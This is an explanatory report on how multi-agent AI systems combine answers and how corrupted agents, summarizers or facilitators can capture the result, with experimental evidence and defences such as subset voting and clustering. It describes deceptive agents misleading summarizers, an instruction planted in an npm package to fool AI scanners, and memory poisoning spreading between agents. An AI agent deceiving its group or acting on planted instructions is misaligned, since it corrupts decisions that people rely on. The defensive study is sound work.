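# How groups of AI agents can combine their answers without being captured

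## What is being combined, and what capture means

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task. An agent is a program that runs on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agent takes in a question, may search the web, read files or run code, and returns an answer. Developers often put the same question to several agents at once, then need a procedure to combine the answers into one. Anyone who can manipulate that procedure can decide what the whole group reports.

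### Why one question goes to several agents

*Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in teams of models to the limits on how well a single model can reason and how much it can hold in memory. People also hope that different agents will make different mistakes, so that one agent's error stands out against the others' answers. Ordinary products already use such teams. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a "Model Council" mode that runs one question through GPT and Claude agents at the same time, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and disagree. The search company Perplexity has a feature of the same name in which, according to CIOL, three models answer and a separate model reviews the responses, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes a single answer.

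Zhao, Zhao and colleagues point out in *AgentCDM* that a user needs one clear response, and that some step must reconcile the agents' answers when they contradict or complete each other. This matters more when no person reads the output, for instance when a program installs or blocks software based on the agents' conclusion.

A *collective* is a set of agents whose separate answers are combined into one output. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns their answers into the output, and the *aggregator* is the agent or program that carries out the rule. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) writes this step as *y* = *A*(*R*), where *R* is the set of responses, *A* the rule and *y* the output. The rule may count votes, average the responses, select one of them, or have a language model summarize them all. In the systems the paper describes, a manager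 agent splits a task into subtasks, gives each one to a group of agents, and aggregates that group's responses before moving on. One user request can therefore involve many aggregations, and a bad result from an early subtask goes into the final synthesis along with the sound ones.

The rule for combining answers is distinct from the aggregator, the program that applies the rule. A majority vote may be an excellent rule, but it protects nobody if the aggregator misreports the count.

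### Ten agents and one software package

Suppose a company asks ten agents whether a software package is safe to install. Each agent examines the package and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Eight are *honest agents*, which report what they conclude, whether or not it is right. Each honest agent is right 70% of the time, and they make mistakes independently of one another. The other two are *corrupted agents*, which choose their answers to serve an attacker or a hidden aim. In this example, they always give the wrong answer. The number of agents is *n* and the number of corrupted agents is *f*, so here *n* = 10 and *f* = 2.

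The 70% figure is assumed rather than measured, but it makes the problem realistic in one respect. On average, 5.6 of the eight honest agents will be right and 2.4 will be wrong. Because some honest agents are usually wrong along with the two corrupted ones, nobody can identify the corrupted agents just by looking for wrong answers.

### Which rules published systems use

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of aggregation rules. It reviews 141 papers, gathered up to July 2025, on multi-agent debate, in which agents exchange arguments before the system settles on an answer. The papers contain 151 distinct approaches. In 52.3% of these approaches the agents decide collectively, and in 39.1% a single judge reads the debate and decides. Another 4.0% are hybrids, which usually try for collective agreement and call in a judge if that fails.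 The remaining 4.6% fit none of these descriptions; in one, for example, the user makes the final choice.

Who decides is a separate question from how they decide. Only 97 of the 151 approaches set out a definite procedure, and the shares below are of those 97.

| Procedure | How it produces the output | Share of the 97 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer that most agents give wins | 46.4% |
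| Consensus | The agents continue until all give the same answer, or a limit on rounds stops them | 20.6% |
| Argument evaluation | A judge weighs the arguments and writes a verdict or synthesis | 13.4% |
| Scoring | Agents score or rank the responses, and the best total wins | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | Some votes count for more, for example those of more confident agents | 5.2% |
| Average | The system takes the mean of numerical answers | 4.1% |

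More than a third of the approaches have no formal procedure for the step that determines their output. Many of these probably use a judge, since 59 approaches rely on one and only 13 fall under argument evaluation, although a judge may also work by scores. Where the procedure is just a prompt that asks a model to decide, it is hard to state the rule, let alone how an attacker could manipulate it.

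A single agent can still have special influence in a "collective" method. Motger and colleagues found a summarizer in 21.9% of the approaches they surveyed and a leader, which manages turns and speakers, in 17.2%. Even when agents have equal votes, they may be relying on one agent's summary. The example's assumption that agents make mistakes independently is also optimistic. In 81.5% of the surveyed approaches, all the agents in a debate use the same underlying model, so they are likely to share mistakes.

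An earlier survey found that single deciders were more common. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, examined 52 systems and found that the most common design was "dictatorial", in which one agent has the final say, under a name such as leader, judge, critic or commander. The systems that voted used plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, or a variant such as majority vote. Others had no collective decision procedure or did not specify one. The difference between the two surveys is not evidence of a trend, because the later one covers only debate and the earlier one covers collaboration among agents more broadly.

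### Capture, error and honest disagreement

*Capture* happens when a minority of the agents, or whoever controls the aggregator, imposes an output that goes against what the honest agents' answers support. It differs from ordinary error, which is measured against the truth rather than the honest agents' answers.

Suppose the package contains malicious code. Six honest agents answer "unsafe", while two honest agents miss the code and answer "safe", as do both corrupted agents. If the group then outputs "safe", it has been captured, because the honest agents favoured "unsafe" by six to two. If five of the eight honest agents had missed the code, the output "safe" would be just as wrong and dangerous, but it would not be capture, because it would follow what most of the honest agents concluded. With the example's numbers, a majority of the honest agents are wrong in about 6% of cases, and an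 aggregator that followed them would be wrong too. Reducing those errors requires better agents rather than a better defence against attackers.

The honest agents can also split four to four, which happens about 14% of the time. Two corrupted agents then decide the majority vote, six to four. This does not count as capture because there was no honest verdict to overturn, but the consequences for the company that installs the package are the same.

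Honest disagreement can look like corruption from the outside. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that when agents each receive a different part of the evidence, an honest specialist can be an outlier precisely because it saw information that the others did not. Suppose one of the ten agents opens an obscure installation script, finds the malicious code, and answers "unsafe" while the other nine answer "safe". A rule that discards unusual answers would throw away the only one based on the relevant evidence. If all agents see the same material, "what the honest agents' answers support" can reasonably mean the answer that most of them give. But a simple count is no longer a good measure of whether capture has occurred once agents see different things, because their reasons then matter as well as their number.

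An attacker may also settle for preventing any decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of eight honest agents and one to four corrupted ones. The corrupted agents mostly blocked agreement and rarely steered the group to a value of their own. The experiment used a single attack strategy and models from one family, so it is weak evidence about what a cleverer attacker would achieve. Preventing a decision is not in itself capture, but it has the same effect if the system's default suits the attacker, for example if a company installs any package on which the agents reach no verdict by the end of the day.

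### Where capture can happen

The most obvious way to capture a group is through its agents' answers. Corrupted agents submit whatever answers will push the combining rule towards the output they want, and they need to push less when the honest agents are more evenly divided.

Capture can also happen earlier, while agents are exchanging answers. If agents read each other's answers before giving their final ones, a corrupted agent can influence what the honest agents believe. The honest agents may then sincerely report a false conclusion, and a fair vote will approve it. Capture should therefore be judged against the answers the honest agents would have given without the corrupted agents' messages. Opportunities for such influence are common. In 72.2% of the approaches that Motger and colleagues reviewed, every agent's messages reach every other agent.

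The aggregator can also be captured. Someone who controls it doesn't need to corrupt any of the ten agents, because the aggregator can drop answers, misstate them or ignore them altogether. Zhao, Wang and Peng criticize dictatorial designs for depending entirely on one agent. Mieczkowski and colleagues report that decentralized teams are vulnerable too, but in different ways from centralized ones.

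Finally, someone chooses who takes part and what to ask them. Whoever selects the ten agents can pick ones that will probably agree with each other. Whoever writes the question can ask whether the package contains any *known* malware, and the correct answer may be "no" even when the package is dangerous. The agents may all be honest and the votes counted correctly, so an audit of the answers and the vote would find nothing wrong.

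### What the attacker can do and know

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows and can do. Here, *f* of the *n* agents are corrupted, the other *n* − *f* are honest, and the designers do not know which are which. Wang and colleagues describe several ways an attacker could gain control of agents. A system may include agents from untrusted outside suppliers, one of several organizations running the agents may be malicious, or the attacker may break into the computer running a previously honest agent. The corrupted agents can send any response, and they can collude by working out their responses together.

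An attacker may want one particular false output (a targeted attack) or any output other than the correct one (an untargeted attack). In the example, these aims are the same because only one verdict is wrong.

In the worst case, the attacker knows both the aggregation rule and the honest agents' answers before choosing what the corrupted agents will report. An attacker could plausibly know the rule, because developers may publish it to show that their system is trustworthy. Knowing all the honest answers is less likely, since the attacker would have to tap the channel between the agents and the aggregator, for example. Wang and colleagues accept that this case may be uncommon in practice but study it because it gives an upper limit on the threat. A design that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less. Relying on secrecy is riskier, because the design may fail as soon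 as someone guesses the rule.

An agent can give bad answers for several reasons, not all of which involve a deliberate attack. It may malfunction or invent a fact. It may follow an instruction that someone has planted in the material it reads. For example, The Hacker News (2025) reported on a package in npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, that contained a sentence written to convince AI security scanners that its code was legitimate. The agent may also be disloyal, with a hidden aim of its own or of its maker. In all these cases, the aggregator receives an answer but no reliable account of why the agent gave it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats faulty and adversarial agents together because the other agents cannot tell them apart.

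An agent that is merely mistaken still counts as honest, because it reports what it concludes. But a broken agent counts toward the number of arbitrary answers a rule can withstand, just as a hijacked one does. If a rule can withstand at most two, one broken agent and one hijacked agent reach the limit. The main practical difference is that broken agents don't choose the most damaging answer or coordinate on purpose, so worst-case calculations will often overstate the harm they do.

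Treating *f*, the number of corrupted agents, as fixed is a simplification. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious intent to others that trust it, until the whole network is compromised, and how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect its behaviour weeks later. In the software package example, if the planted instruction is in the package, all ten agents may read it, and *f* then depends on how many of them follow it. A guarantee for *f* = 2 is therefore useful only if there is some reason to think that *f* will stay at two.

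### How to judge a design

Three questions apply to every design for combining answers. How many corrupted agents can it tolerate? How far can they move the output if their number stays within that limit? How much accuracy does the protection lose, and how much computation and delay does it add? A design has to be judged on all three. A rule that always returns "unsafe" tolerates any number of corrupted agents, and they cannot move its output, but it also stops the company using it from installing anything safe.

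Much of the work relevant to these questions is older than language models. Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, and took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. It has exact results about which properties a voting rule can have at the same time, and about when a voter can gain by misreporting a preference. However, its voters often just want different things, while the ten agents face a question that has a correct answer.

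Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as a way of questioning a panel of experts. The experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers. The facilitator is in much the same position as an aggregator. Decades of research on the method provide evidence on what people gain and lose by answering before they hear from each other.

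Byzantine fault tolerance is a area of computer science that deals with networks in which some machines may behave arbitrarily, even sending different messages to different recipients. The work goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues connect it to groups of language-model agents. It provides protocols that can work without a trusted centre, and exact limits on how many faulty participants those protocols can tolerate.

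## One agent summarizes all the others

The most direct way to combine answers is to give them all to one model and ask it to write the output. In the package example, each of the ten agents writes a short report on what it examined and concluded. A program pastes the ten reports into one prompt with the original question and an instruction to combine them. Another model, the summarizer, reads the prompt and writes a verdict with its reasons. The company sees only that text unless someone has arranged to keep the reports.

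*Selection* means choosing one of the existing answers, while *synthesis* means writing a new one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) explains that a synthesizing model can combine passages, reorganize arguments and add connecting explanations, so its output may match none of the inputs. This freedom makes the design useful, but it also means that no formula determines the verdict from the ten reports.

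### Mixture of agents

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) stacked this step in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all of those answers, then writes its own. After one or more rounds, a single model writes the final output. The instruction to the combining models includes a warning that some answers may be biased or incorrect, and a request for a refined reply rather than a copy. It doesn't specify how much weight to give an answer that many proposers share.

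Their main system used six open models and three layers. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with GPT-4's answer. After a correction for answer length, the system's win rate was 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o alone. Models tended to write better answers after reading other models' answers, even when the answers they read were worse than what they could write unaided.

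The design is popular partly because it needs no training and works on free text. Voting requires matching answers, and ten security reports won't match word for word. A summarizer can also combine partial knowledge. If one agent notices that the package reads saved passwords and another notices that it contacts an unknown server, neither fact alone may settle the question, but a model that reads both reports can connect them.

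### Synthesis against selection when nobody attacks

In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that synthesis can merge knowledge. They collected answers to geography questions from five models and had one of the five fuse them. The fused answers were correct 58.6% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the best of the five models alone and 40.5% for the model that did the fusing. Selecting the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest gave 49.8%. In translation from English into German, Russian and Chinese, the fused text scored higher than the best of its five inputs, which no selection method could achieve. Results on mathematics were mixed.

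Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, examined where the benefit comes from. A small model read four earlier solutions to a competition mathematics problem and then answered it. Farmanfarmaian compared this with a vote among the four solutions, and with the same model solving the problem again without seeing those solutions.

| Correct solutions among the four | Read all four, then answer | Vote | Solve afresh |
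|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 0% | 27.7% |
| One | 67.2% | 15.6% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 96.0% | 59.7% |

Reading the four solutions had its largest advantage over voting when only one of them was right. When two or more were right, voting did at least as well and needed no extra model run. When all four were wrong, the model did worse after reading them than if it had started again, although nobody had written them to mislead. The experiment covered one model and 60 problems. The advantage over a fresh attempt in the middle row did not pass the study's statistical test.

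Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, got the opposite result from Khairi and colleagues. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics. When a panel of judge models selected the best answer, the team had a win rate of 81% against a single Opus model. When Claude Sonnet synthesized the three answers, the win rate fell to 18%. But the same judges selected and graded the answers. With independent judges, the win rates were 61% for selection and 31% for synthesis. Sonnet may also write less well than Opus, which would make synthesis look worse than it is.

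A smaller comparison had a similar result. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual reasoning puzzles. A judge that read the candidates' reasoning solved seven more cases than a majority vote, and in all seven a minority had the right answer. Allowing the judge to synthesize a new solution added only one more. So for a question like "safe or unsafe?", most of the benefit probably comes from having a model read the reasons, and the company would lose little by having it select an answer instead of writing a new one. Synthesis is easier to justify when the output is a long text or when different agents hold different pieces of the answer.

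Poor inputs make the result worse even without an attacker. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the answers from six different proposers with six answers from the strongest one, which raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 59.1% to 65.7%. They concluded that the design is quite sensitive to the quality of its inputs.

### A corrupted summarizer

A corrupted summarizer, like any corrupted aggregator, can overrule all ten agents, and it can justify its false verdict with a plausible account of the evidence. It can also distort the result less visibly, by describing an eight-to-two split as "mixed findings". Adding honest agents doesn't help, because the company sees their reports only through the summarizer.

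Any protection has to come from outside the summary. The company can keep the original reports and have a simple program count the verdicts, then investigate when the count and the summary disagree. This works for verdicts like "safe" or "unsafe", but a count can't show whether two pages of prose fairly represent ten reports. Choosing the summarizer at random makes it harder for one corrupted agent to do the summarizing every time, but whichever agent is chosen can still write anything.

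### An honest summarizer that one report can sway

An honest summarizer may still give one report more weight than several others. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024) tested models up to GPT-4 on film reviews and medical trial results. The summaries changed too much when the researchers reordered the inputs, and too little when they changed the ratio of positive to negative inputs.

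*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred statements attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. An agent that claims authority or repeats itself might therefore count for more than one vote in the summary.

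The number of agents that give an answer does have some influence on the summary. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to follow the majority, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries of 1,000 public comments represented minority opinions less well than others, whichever model wrote them. But the weight of each report also depends on its wording, order and apparent authority, and a corrupted agent controls at least the wording of its own report. Because the weights are not fixed in advance, nobody can name a number of corrupted agents, *f*, that an honest summarizer is guaranteed to withstand.

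### One deceptive agent among seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured how much damage such an agent can do to a mixture of agents. Their system had seven agents in three layers: three proposers, three second-layer agents that read the proposers' reports, and one final summarizer. The first two layers mainly used WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. The summarizer was usually Llama-3.1-70B, but some tests used other models.

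The first task used 500 hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages and four answer choices per question. The summarizer never saw the passage, so it had to rely on the second layer's reports. Honest agents had the passage and the correct answer, and argued for that answer without stating it outright. Deceptive agents argued for a wrong answer, and the more damaging kind also argued against the right one. The second task was AlpacaEval, where deceptive agents tried to make the summarizer conclude the opposite of what the other reports supported.

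The damage was worst when Wolf and colleagues divided the passage among the agents, so that none had all of it. With Mixtral as the summarizer, the honest team answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. One deceptive agent in the second layer cut that to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that Mixtral scored with neither the passage nor any reports. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-70B had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the summarizer of an honest team. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, the rate fell to 37.9%, so the team no longer had any advantage over the model alone.

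Dividing the passage made deception more effective because the other agents could not fully check or replace what the deceptive agent reported. The loss of information explains only part of the fall in accuracy. When the researchers removed the deceptive agent's report along with its piece of the passage, accuracy was 15 to 45 percentage points higher than with the false report, depending on the summarizer and the type of deception.

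A larger summarizer helped on the reading task. These are the results when every agent except the summarizer had the full passage and the deceptive agents were of the more damaging kind:

| Summarizer | All honest | One deceptive agent | Three deceptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

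Most of the improvement came between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. With three deceptive agents, even the largest model scored below the 45.9% it achieved with no reports. On AlpacaEval, larger summarizers gave better answers overall, but one deceptive agent reduced performance by about the same amount at every summarizer size. When the deceptive agent was the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the win rate fell by 11.3 points, compared with 4.5 and 7.0 points for two smaller models.

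Less intuitively, deceptive agents did more damage on the reading task when they were farther from the summarizer. Three in the first layer cut accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer, right next to the summarizer, left it at 64.2%. Second-layer agents read the proposers' reports before writing their own, and truthful reports apparently made the deceptive agents' arguments less effective. When Wolf and colleagues made the deceptive agents ignore those reports, they did more damage in the second layer. When the deceptive agents were in the first layer, the three honest agents in the second layer knew the correct answer but still failed to repair the result.

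These figures don't apply directly to the ten-agent example. The deceptive agent was one of seven in the system but one of only three whose reports the summarizer read. On the reading task, the agents supplied only arguments, so the summarizer had no verdicts to count, and it couldn't consult the passage. These conditions all favoured the attacker. But the honest agents had the correct answer in advance, while each honest agent in the package example is wrong 30% of the time.

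### Defences, and what they cost

Wolf and colleagues tried several defences against a single deceptive agent in the divided-passage test. One borrows from Venice, which elected its doge, or head of state, through alternating lotteries and votes. The summarizer answers repeatedly, each time with a different subset of the second-layer reports, and the most common answer wins. This raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Three reports form seven non-empty subsets, four of which include the deceptive report, so the correct answer will usually lose unless the summarizer reaches it from at least one of those four. This may explain why the improvement was modest.

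Grouping similar answers worked better. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm sorts the texts into two clusters. In one version, the summarizer first writes an answer from each subset of reports, the system discards the smaller cluster of answers, and the summarizer writes a final answer from the rest, reaching 80% accuracy. Another version, which uses less computation, clusters the reports themselves and discards the smaller cluster before the summarizer reads anything. It reached 82%. On AlpacaEval, both versions restored the win rate to about 50%, matching the honest team's.

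The clustering filter always forms two clusters, so with three reports it discards one even when all three agents are honest. If two of the three were deceptive and gave similar reports, it would probably discard the honest one. In the package example, it could discard the report from the one agent that found the malicious code. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping every report and telling the summarizer which cluster each belonged to. This would have preserved the dissenting report, but accuracy reached only 55%.

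*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) isolated mathematics problems that most agents got wrong but a minority got right. A majority vote fails on all of these by definition. A method that compared the agents' reasoning at the points where they diverged recovered the correct answer for 65% of them on one test and 82% on another. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes an aggregator trained partly to recover correct minority answers. Such methods can't work if a filter has already removed those answers. But a summarizer that can adopt a well-argued minority answer can also adopt one from corrupted agents, and neither the filter nor the summarizer can distinguish the two.

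### Tests on newer models

Wolf and colleagues used models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested five more recent summarizers, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each read a single worker agent's report without seeing the source. The summarizers made no mistakes when the worker was honest, but they gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases when an attacker had misled the worker. When they could see the original source, none of the five made a mistake, even though the workers were still misled.

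Wang and Mannby conclude that the summarizers lacked evidence rather than judgement. The test provides little evidence about panels, because no honest report contradicted the false one. It suggests that a better model cannot correct a false report without other evidence to check it against. Wang and Mannby found a similar pattern in Claude Code, a commercial programming tool. Opus 5 accepted a forged record in one of 180 runs when it searched the files itself, and in 75 when it relied on a weaker model to search them.

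Evidence on whole panels is more mixed. When one of three agents in *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) deliberately gave wrong answers to difficult exam questions, accuracy fell 3 to 10 points, depending on how the system connected its agents. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that discussed a ranking task performed only slightly worse when one member tried to sabotage it, apparently because discussion diluted any unusual contribution, including an expert's. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a summarizer, but both suggest that the near-total collapse in the divided-passage test is not typical when the other agents can judge the question for themselves.

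In practice, the company checking a package can let the summarizer open the files that the ten reports describe and require it to quote the lines that support its verdict. This takes more work, since the summarizer repeats some of what the agents did. Opening the files also exposes the summarizer to any instructions an attacker has planted in them.

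## Blind answers first: the Delphi method

A summarizer can distort the agents' reports only after the agents have written them. If agents read each other's work, a corrupted agent can change what the honest agents believe before they write their reports. The Delphi method makes this harder by starting with a *blind round*, in which each panelist answers before seeing anyone else's answer. After that, panelists learn what the others think only through a facilitator.

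### How the method works

Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classical procedure in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. In an open first round, the panelists say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns these into a questionnaire. The panelists answer with numerical estimates. The facilitator sends back the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and the panelists revise. Anyone outside the middle half may have to explain why. This continues until the answers stop changing much. The output is the mean or median of the final estimates, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 panelists and say three rounds of numerical questions are generally enough.

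These features make several routes to capture harder. In a meeting, a senior member's opinion carries extra weight, but anonymity hides whose opinion it is. The first person to speak can set the starting point for everyone else, but nobody speaks first in a blind round. People who have defended a position in public may not want to abandon it, and people in a minority may give in to the majority. With a questionnaire, they can change or keep their answers in private. A chair can announce a consensus that doesn't exist, but Delphi uses an average in which every final answer counts equally.

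The protection against the majority is only partial, because the feedback tells everyone where the majority stands. It can also carry the influence of corrupted panelists. Suppose the ten agents report the probability that the package is malicious, and the company blocks it if the average is at least 50%. The eight honest agents all report 70% and the two corrupted agents report 0%. The average is 56%, so the company blocks the package. Now suppose there are two more rounds, and in each one the honest agents move halfway towards the average they receive:

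| Round | Honest agents | Corrupted agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (blind) | 70% | 0% | 56% |
| 2 | 63% | 0% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 0% | 45.4% |

After the third round, the company installs the package. The corrupted agents could not have caused this in the blind round, because they had already given the lowest possible answer. The halfway step is an assumption, and agents that trusted the feedback less would move more slowly. If the feedback had been a median, it would have stayed at 70% and the honest agents would not have moved.

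### Evidence from human panels

Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of getting an answer from a group. In 12 studies, Delphi was more accurate than an average of answers from people who never interacted. It was less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with one or two ties, depending on which of Rowe and Wright's two published counts is used.

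The comparison with a plain average is more useful here, because averaging the blind answers is the simpler alternative to a full Delphi. The 12 wins suggest that later rounds help. But Rowe and Wright cite experiments in which panelists who revised their answers without feedback did as well as, or better than, those who received it. Some of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from giving people a second try.

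Other structured methods do about as well. In the nominal group technique, people give private estimates, talk, and then give private estimates again. Of six studies that compared it with Delphi, two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference.

Most of these experiments tested a simplified version of Delphi. RAND designed the method for experts, but researchers often recruited students and asked them for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. They usually skipped the open first round and sent back only a mean or median, with no reasons. A student who is guessing has little reason to defend the guess and may sensibly move towards the average of the other students' guesses. In a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, panels became more accurate over the rounds when the questions were in their own field and less accurate when they were not.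 Rowe and Wright warn that, on a harsh reading, the studies tested different techniques under one name and reveal little about Delphi itself.

Agreement among the panelists is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that the spread of answers in RAND's experiments usually narrowed steadily from round to round, which can happen whether or not the answers improve.

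The type of feedback seems to matter. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panelists the group's average, some the other panelists' reasons without an average, and some no feedback. Panelists who received reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright recommend sending an average together with anonymous reasons from every panelist.

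This advice is risky for a panel under attack. A corrupted panelist who can submit only a number has limited influence on the feedback, especially if it is a median, but one who can also submit reasons can write a persuasive false argument. The facilitator will then pass that argument to every honest panelist without a name that might make them suspicious. The human studies measured accuracy among people who were trying to answer correctly, so they can't show how often such an argument would succeed.

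### What a dishonest facilitator can do

Delphi has no chair, but its facilitator has much of a chair's power. The facilitator usually chooses the panelists, words the questions, edits the comments, calculates the averages and decides when to stop. The panelists never meet, so they cannot easily check what the facilitator tells them about each other.

Several researchers in the 1970s tested this weakness by giving their panels invented figures as feedback. Cyphert and Gant published an early experiment of this kind in 1971. OBrien (1978) reviewed these experiments in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* and reported that the average second-round answer moved toward the invented figures. OBrien concluded that Delphi can guide opinion as well as collect it.

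Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, described one of these experiments in detail. They asked 21 participants to rate the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they showed participants a false distribution of ratings for one goal, minimizing construction and operating costs, with a lower average than the true one. They chose this goal partly because the participants already seemed to agree about it, and they expected the false figures to surprise most of them. A number of participants moved towards the false average anyway. The researchers then reported the second-round ratings truthfully, and by the third round most of the effect had disappeared.

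Scheibe and colleagues thought a small effect was permanent. The goal's average rating fell from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth. This is weak evidence, because the averages for four of the eight goals they had left alone changed more, although this was the only goal whose average fell. The temporary shift is more convincing, and a facilitator who wanted a particular result would not correct the figures after one round.

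The participants were also rating priorities, which have no correct answer. An agent that has found malicious code in a package has a better reason than they did to ignore a false average. The agents most likely to shift toward that average are those that examined the package and found nothing conclusive, and their votes may decide a close result.

The participants who had moved closest to the majority tended to be less satisfied with the exercise afterward. They also reported more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues suggested that anonymity may have encouraged some people to move their written answers toward the majority while keeping their original views. If so, collecting answers privately does not ensure that people give their real opinions.

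Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) was a much broader attack. After examining about 150 studies, Sackman charged that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and urged governments and companies to stop using it until researchers had validated it experimentally. Sackman also objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, and poorly defined standards for choosing experts.

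The critique provoked a full journal issue of responses, according to OBrien. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's developers, called it a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconceptions, but accepted that many other criticisms of the method were justified. Another respondent, Twiss, argued that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Sackman had conceded that the case against most applied Delphi studies was "suggested, but not proven". The false-feedback experiments support part of the critique because they show that a facilitator can move a panel by suggestion, but they don't show that facilitators commonly do so.

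One change to the method addresses the complaint about false consensus without settling that dispute. Scheibe and colleagues proposed ending a Delphi when the distribution of answers becomes stable, even if the panelists still disagree. They compared the number of people at each point on the scale in successive rounds, added up the differences, and divided by two, because one person who moves changes the count at two points. For one goal, this gave six net changes among 21 people (28.6%) between the first and second rounds, and two (9.5%) between the second and third. They treated a change of less than 15% as stable. Under this rule, a panel that remains split six to four can report the split, and the facilitator has no reason to keep pressing the four to change their answers.

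### Delphi panels made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models for both the panelists and the facilitator. Each of five panelists received a different expert persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and gave an estimate with reasons. The facilitator then summarized the range of estimates and the main arguments without naming anyone or recommending a value, and the panelists revised their answers. A three-round human Delphi typically takes three to four months, but Lorenz and Fritz reran one human study of ransomware risk with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for about $11.

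In their main accuracy test, panels predicted how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panelists saw the other agents' scores and estimated the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since overtaken by newer models, the correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores. The test is good evidence for averaging blind answers, but it used a single round and no mediator, so it didn't test the rest of the Delphi procedure.

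In the ransomware study, the mediator's summary brought panelists running on the same model closer together but barely reduced the disagreement between models. Personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task before they saw the summary and 0.5 afterwards. The same persona running on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of answers in the first round and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread at the end.

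One question from that study shows how an accurate summary can lead a panelist to abandon the right answer. The panelists had to estimate the average ransom. Their briefing gave the average payment by victims who paid, $550,000, and the share of victims who paid, 30%. The question was meant to cover only victims who paid, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five Opus panelists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. The mediator correctly reported a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The fifth panelist then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

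Nobody had tried to mislead that panelist. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panelist with the right reading received similar feedback, kept its answer, and explained why the others were probably answering a different question. So the outcome varies between models, and two panelists are too few to say how often each occurs.

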